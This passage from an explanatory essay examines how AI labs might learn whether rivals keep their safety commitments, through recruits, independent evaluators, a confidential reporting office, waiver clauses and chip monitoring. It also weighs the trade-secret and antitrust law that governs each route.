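Labs need some of these measures, because a stolen model could do great harm. But the measures also reduce the number of people who could recognise a broken safety commitment. Suppose Lab B restricts access so that 50 people know about the skipped test instead of 200, and fear of lawsuits makes each of them half as likely to say something usable after joining Lab A. Lab A's chance of hearing about the skipped test within a year would fall from 70 to 14 per cent.

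A single lab that abuses its recruits' knowledge could make it harder for every lab to learn about broken safety commitments, including labs that never asked recruits an improper question.

### Racing to the precipice

Knowledge of a rival's technology can also make a race more dangerous. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman explored this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), using a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI system.

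Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so more safety makes a team slower. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system doesn't cause a disaster, so a winner that chose 0.3 would have a 70 per cent chance of causing one.

Each team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, *μ*, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When *μ* is low, a weak team can overtake a strong one by cutting safety.

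The table applies the model's formulas to two teams with *e* equal to 1.

| What each team knows | Safety level of the winner | Average risk of disaster if *μ* = 1 | Average risk of disaster if *μ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | Half of *μ* | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | Half its own capability | 67% | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | Its lead over the other team, up to 1 | 67% | 42% |

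When both capabilities are public, the weaker team will accept almost any risk to win, because it has nothing to lose. The stronger team can then be only as safe as its lead allows. The risk is 10 per cent if it leads by 0.9 and 90 per cent if it leads by 0.1. A team that doesn't know how close the race is can't adjust its safety to its lead, and in the model it takes fewer risks on average.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities, but this does not hold for every set of numbers. In the table, learning the rival's capability makes no difference when *μ* is 1. If *μ* stays at 1 and *e* is reduced to 0.5, the risk falls from 56 to 42 per cent when capabilities become public, under the same formulas. A team that can tolerate losing takes fewer risks to overtake the leader, so a leader that knows its position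 can be more careful.

In such a race, new hires could tell a lab how close its rival is, which encourages both labs to cut safety if the race is close and hostile. They could also bring know-how that helps the weaker lab catch up. If *e* is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.8, the risk is 20 per cent. Stolen know-how that halved the lead would raise it to 60 per cent.

In the real race, labs can sell good models without finishing first, and they can already judge much of a rival's capability from its released models. Staff who change labs mainly add knowledge of unreleased models and the methods behind them. Trade-secret law protects that knowledge most clearly, so the law may make the race safer in this respect.

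### Would news about safety calm the race?

A compliance fact gives Lab A information about Lab B's safety level rather than its capability, so the model's warning doesn't directly apply. The teams in the model make no promises and choose their safety levels without seeing each other's.

Even so, learning that a rival is careful would not necessarily help. Suppose the two teams are equally capable, *e* is 1, and they are in a single, winner-take-all race. If one team learns that its rival has chosen a safety level of 0.9, it can win by choosing 0.89. The rival, if it finds out, can respond with 0.88, and so on down.

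Labs that have made a shared commitment are in a different position if each would rather hold back together than race. In the earlier example, Lab A needed to be more than 75 per cent confident that Lab B was keeping its promise in order to hold back. Suppose a rumour has cut that confidence to 70 per cent, and then a former Lab B tester says that Lab B ran every test on time. If the tester would say this 90 per cent of the time when it was true and 30 per cent when it was false, Lab A's confidence would rise to about 88 per cent, which is enough for it to keep holding back.

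The tester's remark might still break a confidentiality agreement, but Lab B would have little reason to sue over it and more reason to worry about a false or outdated report of a breach. Information about compliance is therefore more likely to calm the race when labs mostly keep their promises and the reports are accurate. A true report of a breach may speed up the race, although Lab A was already holding back alone.

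New hires who say whether their old lab kept its safety commitments usually reveal other things too. Someone who moved from Lab B to Lab A could reassure Lab A by saying only that Lab B ran every test before launch. But if they added that Lab B had finished the model last week, Lab A would also learn that a new model was nearly ready, and might hurry its own.

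## What can a lab properly do with what a new hire tells it?

Suppose a tester leaves Lab B for Lab A in San Francisco and tells a manager there, "They gave the new model to staff on 3 June and started testing on 10 June." Nobody asked for this information, and the tester brought no documents. Lab A can probably act on a bare fact like this without breaking trade-secret law, though the tester may have broken a contract by revealing it. On the earlier assumptions, the tester's claim has only a 37 per cent chance of being true.

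### The choices and their costs

Lab A could do nothing. That keeps the tester out of trouble and may be a sensible response to a test that ran a week late. But if the report is true, Lab A keeps holding back while its rival doesn't, and its recruits learn that speaking up achieves little. At the least, a lawyer could note the model, the test and the two dates, so that Lab A would recognise a second report of the same breach.

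Asking Lab B privately might clear up a misunderstanding within a day, for example if another team had run the test on 1 June. It would also give Lab B time to change its records. Few people will have moved from Lab B's testing team to Lab A since June, so Lab B could probably guess who had talked.

Lab A could instead help the tester find an independent lawyer and, if Lab B may have broken a law, help the tester report it to California's attorney general. This protects the tester better than anything Lab A can do itself, but Lab A may never hear the result.

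If independent evaluators of the kind Amodei proposed already work inside Lab B, Lab A could send them the claim to save them searching. Suppose Lab B runs 100 safety tests a quarter and the evaluators have time to check the dates of five. If they choose at random, they have a 5 per cent chance of checking the late test, but with Lab A's tip they can go straight to it. Lab A needs to pass on only the model, the test and the dates.

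However, Lab B decides whether to let evaluators in, and its contract with them may stop them from telling Lab A what they find. Lab A may eventually also be able to write to the outside auditors promised in the White House accord.

Going public would put more pressure on Lab B and warn customers who rely on its tests. If the accusation were false, Lab B could sue Lab A for defamation. Even a true accusation might expose the tester to a lawsuit, and Lab A's other recruits would notice.

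Before Lab A drops its own promise, it should check whether Lab B has kept its word, unless checking and waiting would lose it more than it can expect to gain from the check. Dropping the promise straight away may be the most tempting choice, and Lab A can do it without explaining why. In the earlier example, Lab A gains *g* if both labs hold back and loses 3*g* if it holds back alone. With 63 per cent confidence in Lab B, it can expect to lose 0.48*g* by holding back (0.63*g* − 0.37 × 3*g*), and dropping the promise avoids that loss. But if Lab A could find out the truth first, it would hold back only if Lab B had kept its word, and could expect to gain 0.63*g*.

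OpenAI planned for a similar situation in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework. It might relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after rigorously confirming that the risks had changed, and it would announce the adjustment publicly. One recruit's memory of two dates would not be enough to confirm that. In California, a large developer that materially changes its published framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so Lab A could not always drop a promise quietly.

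Lab A should probably keep its promise for a fixed period, perhaps a month, while someone with access to Lab B's records checks the dates.

### Why people discount a rival's accusation

Lab A may win customers and recruits if Lab B looks careless, so it has a motive to accuse Lab B whether or not the story is true. Suppose outsiders initially see a 10 per cent chance that Lab B skipped a safety test. They expect Lab A to accuse it half the time if it did, and a quarter of the time if it did not. The accusation should then raise their estimate to only 18 per cent. Now suppose the accusation comes instead from an independent evaluator, which would also report a real breach half the time but would accuse a lab that had done the test only 2 per cent of the time. Their estimate should then rise to 74 per cent.

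In a related dispute in 2026, AI companies asked Washington for more safety regulation and for antitrust exemptions that would let them agree on limits to development. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned their sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration described the request as digging a moat, meaning a barrier against competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Karpf likewise pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to go public when Amodei called for slower progress.

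People have more reason to believe an accusation when the accuser gives something up to make it. Lab A could keep its promise while the accusation is unresolved, publish its own testing dates, and invite the evaluator to examine both labs by the same standard. If it drops its promise on the day it accuses Lab B, people will reasonably suspect that it wanted an excuse.

The best corroboration is a record that neither Lab A nor the tester created, such as an email in which Lab B booked an outside evaluator for 10 June. Lab A can also test Lab B's models itself. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, but only publicly released ones. Antitrust concerns may discourage labs from going further, according to comments by the International Center for Law & Economics. Testing a released model can show that it is dangerous, but not what Lab B's staff were using in the first week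 of June.

### Pressure through recruitment

Amodei asks new hires to write down why they chose Anthropic and send their reasons to the companies they turned down. This puts pressure on rivals without revealing any secrets. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*, quoted Amodei as saying at a 2024 conference that "after that's happened five times, the other company gets really sick of it". He said the other company soon has a team doing the same thing.

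A mover could use the same method after a breach. If the tester writes to Lab B's managers to explain that they quit because staff got an untested model, the tester discloses nothing confidential outside the company. The managers learn that they lost a tester because of the breach, and they may want to avoid losing another.

Amodei wrote that this kind of pressure works best when it comes from the leading company. Recruits may also have reasons for moving that they don't mention. According to Fore, the average Anthropic employee's stake was worth more than $40 million when the company listed on the stock market in November 2026. A rival that loses a candidate to Anthropic could easily conclude that it needs to raise pay rather than do more testing.

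### Keeping secrets out without silencing recruits

Whether Lab A hears about the skipped test may depend on what it tells recruits in their first week. A careful lab has recruits confirm in writing that they have returned their old employer's files and won't use or reveal its confidential information. It may also keep a recruit who worked on Lab B's training team off the most similar project for a few months. These rules protect Lab A if Lab B sues.

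Recruits may take such rules as a ban on mentioning Lab B, in which case Lab A would probably not hear about the skipped test. Lab A could make an exception by asking recruits who think a former employer broke a safety promise to call a designated lawyer, and not to tell their manager or team. The lawyer would have no part in research or product planning, would stop anyone who began to describe technology, and would write down only the promise, the model and the dates.

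But that lawyer would still work for Lab A. Since *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), American companies have been able to keep their lawyers' conversations with employees confidential. The protection belongs to the company, which can waive it without asking the employee. A court might also treat anything the lawyer heard as known to Lab A. If the tester accidentally revealed a training method, Lab B could argue that its secret had reached Lab A.

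An outside lawyer who acts only for the recruit avoids most of this. Lawyers' professional rules generally let Lab A pay the bill if the recruit agrees and Lab A doesn't interfere. Lab B could still complain that a competitor had paid for the accusation. Lab A could answer that complaint well if it offered every new hire a few hours with such a lawyer before anyone knew what the hire might say.

### What competitors may tell each other

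Antitrust law makes it risky for Lab A to settle the matter by calling Lab B. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Exchanging information isn't automatically illegal, because it can make markets more competitive, as the Supreme Court recognised in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978). Courts therefore weigh its effects case by case. They worry most about exchanges of current and future prices and output, because competitors who know each other's plans can coordinate without a formal agreement.

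Asking whether Lab B ran a test last June is fairly safe. Asking "When is your next model coming out?" is much riskier, and saying "We'll delay ours if you delay yours" is proposing an agreement to restrict output.

A safety motive may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was unsafe. A September 2026 lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI business) of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The four labs may have to deal with the 1978 precedent.

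Labs may avoid even lawful conversations if they fear a lawsuit, as an analysis in Lawfare argued. They also have little official guidance, because the federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in the last weeks of the Biden administration without replacing them, as the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) complained. The agencies began asking for views on new guidance in February 2026, according to ProMarket.

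A group of labs can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. In 2000 the department gave such a letter to the Electric Power Research Institute, which wanted energy companies to share information about cyberattacks. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption for AI safety, but many wanted such guidance. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that hurt competition. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves labs more room to work together than the debate suggests.

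Congress may make some exchanges safer. In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, under which labs could share information about certain security risks. The examples in the bill's summary (Schiff, 2026) include adversaries stealing American models or turning them into weapons. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before acting together and prove that their conduct qualified. Schnabel and Crane (2026) supported the bill in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, arguing that legal uncertainty deters legitimate cooperation. Senators also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But a test that Lab B chose to skip doesn't look much like an attack by an adversary, so Lab A probably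 couldn't rely on the Schiff–Banks bill to discuss it.

An intermediary lowers the risk because the two labs never have to communicate directly. It can receive the dates and model names in confidence and tell Lab A only whether Lab B kept its promise. The federal antitrust agencies once took a similar approach to surveys of prices and wages in health care. They said they would not normally challenge a survey if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and each figure combined at least five providers. That policy is only a rough model, because the agencies withdrew it in 2023 and a finding about Lab B can't be anonymous.

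Each lab would also have to decide alone how to respond to a finding. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers set up their own tribunal and jointly refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. The Supreme Court held that this boycott was illegal, even if the copying was also illegal. Labs that agreed to punish Lab B together could face the same objection.

### An independent office for reports

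Parts of such an intermediary already exist. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but the agreement does not cover broken safety commitments. An AI information-sharing centre is also planned, according to ProMarket, to circulate warnings about security threats. Worried AI staff can use AIWI's Third Opinion service to put questions to outside experts without having to reveal confidential information. The non-profit Psst stores what people report in an encrypted "digital safe" and looks for others with similar concerns. LawAI recommended a government hotline or office for reports about AI, partly because an official channel could handle trade secrets securely.

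Lab A can't use any of these to establish whether Lab B kept its promise. An office that could establish this would take reports from anyone who had worked at any of the labs, so it would be better than Lab A at matching reports. Lab A's own recruits make an average of 1.2 reports of the skipped test a year, which gives Lab A a 34 per cent chance of hearing at least two within a year. The office would have a 77 per cent chance if 7 per cent of Lab B's staff moved to the three main rivals each year and all of them used it.

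The office could also hold one person's report unopened until someone else made a matching one. Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic analysed this idea in *Information Escrows* (2012). Holding reports this way helps people who would speak up only if they knew they weren't alone. It also delays the reports, so the office should let people choose to have theirs opened at once.

A competitor might try to turn such an office against its rivals. In the 1970s, executives at the boiler-equipment maker McDonnell & Miller used their influence in the American Society of Mechanical Engineers to get a letter from the society suggesting that a rival's safety device was dangerous. One of the company's executives was vice-chairman of the committee that handled the matter. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff then showed the letter to customers. The rival, Hydrolevel, went out of business, and in *American Society of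 Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) the Supreme Court held the society liable.

The office could reduce this danger by keeping lab employees off its staff, hearing from the accused lab before reaching a finding, and publishing how many reports from each lab's recruits turned out to be wrong. It would still need money, and the labs are the obvious source. A fixed levy would help, because no lab could withdraw its funding after an unwelcome finding.

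### A clause that lets people talk to the office

The office could do little if Lab B could sue everyone who contacted it. Each lab would therefore need to waive confidentiality for compliance facts. A clause in plain words might read:

> We will not sue or penalise any current or former employee for telling the office, in confidence, a fact they honestly believe bears on whether we kept a safety promise to the public or to other developers. They may say which promise and model are involved, what happened and when, and who can confirm it. They may not hand over code, model weights, training methods or test questions. The office may ask us for records and must give us 14 days to reply. It may then tell other developers only that we kept the promise, that we broke it, or that it could not find out. This permission overrides any confidentiality agreement we have with the employee.

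The clause works well for the skipped test. The tester gives the office the two dates, and the office asks Lab B for its access records and test log. Trade-secret law doesn't prevent this either, because Lab B has consented to the disclosure. Lab A learns that Lab B broke its promise without learning how good the model is at biology.

The office might still have to interpret the promise. Lab B could reply that only the engineers setting up the test had access before 10 June, and that they don't count as staff using the model. It would be better for the labs to define such terms when they make the promise than for the office to define them during a dispute.

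The hidden training run shows a flaw in the draft. If an employee reports the run in the tenth week of the three-month pause, giving Lab B 14 days to reply would use up most of the time left. When a promise has an end date, Lab B should have perhaps two days. The finding would also unavoidably suggest to Lab A that Lab B has a new model on the way, but Lab B has a weak claim to secrecy about a run it had promised not to start.

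The waiver helps with the hidden run mainly because nobody has to change jobs to use it. If each of the ten people who know about the run had a 5 per cent chance of telling the office during the pause, the chance that at least one did would be 40 per cent. Lab A's chance of learning about the run from its own recruits is about 1.5 per cent. But Lab B chose those ten for their loyalty, and if each had only a 1 per cent chance of telling the office, the chance of at least one report would be about 10 per cent.

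A lab that means to break its promises has a reason not to sign the waiver. But if most of its rivals had signed, its refusal would make them suspicious, and it would have to explain its refusal to candidates who asked. An honest lab might also refuse because it feared leaks from the office. Governments could make the waiver compulsory, but then the check would no longer be informal.

### How formal verification uses people

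In a 2026 essay quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers did so "in a verifiable manner". Reports from recruits could hardly meet that condition, because few recruits could show that a rival had paused. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, includes a version in which several developers share one auditor and all pause if any of their models fails the auditor's tests.

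Researchers who study how countries might check each other's compliance include people as a source of information, but seldom as the main one. In *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (2024), Akash Wasil and colleagues compared ten methods and grouped whistleblowers with satellite images and energy monitoring, as methods that need little or no access from the suspected country. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out six largely independent approaches. Three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes, and the other three use security features built into AI chips or separate devices attached to them. An agreement that used several of these approaches would not collapse because one of them failed.

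Inspecting chips would be a much better way to find a hidden training run than waiting for recruits to reveal it. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and compare the snapshots with the lab's account of its training. If the hidden run occupied 10 per cent of Lab B's chips and each of those chips held a snapshot, a check of 30 chips would have a 96 per cent chance of finding it. That assumes the inspectors know about all of Lab B's chips, but Lab B might have rented some under another name.

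The same equipment would be nearly useless for the skipped test. A safety test needs far less computing power than a large training run, and a chip's records don't show whether the test came before or after staff got the model.

| Way of checking | Skipped test | Hidden training run | Does Lab B have to cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from recruits | Good if many people knew, but often late | Poor, because few people know | No |
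| Evaluators inside Lab B | Good if they can see dated records | Good only if they can see how Lab B uses all its chips | Yes |
| Interviews with current staff | Good if staff feel safe to answer | Fair if inspectors choose whom to interview | Yes |
| Monitoring of chips | Poor | Good if inspectors know about all the chips | Yes |

Lab A would learn more from the signed statements that Scher proposed than from its recruits' silence. When five people from different divisions sign a statement that every test ran on time, a widely known breach could probably stay hidden only if at least four of them were lying or mistaken.

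Current employees may not speak freely in an interview, particularly with a company lawyer in the room. Weapons inspectors have faced a much worse version of this problem. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq the right to interview people without Iraqi officials present, and to take them and their families abroad for the interviews. Someone who has moved from Lab B to Lab A no longer depends on Lab B for a salary. If Lab B had signed the waiver, evaluators could start with the people who had left.
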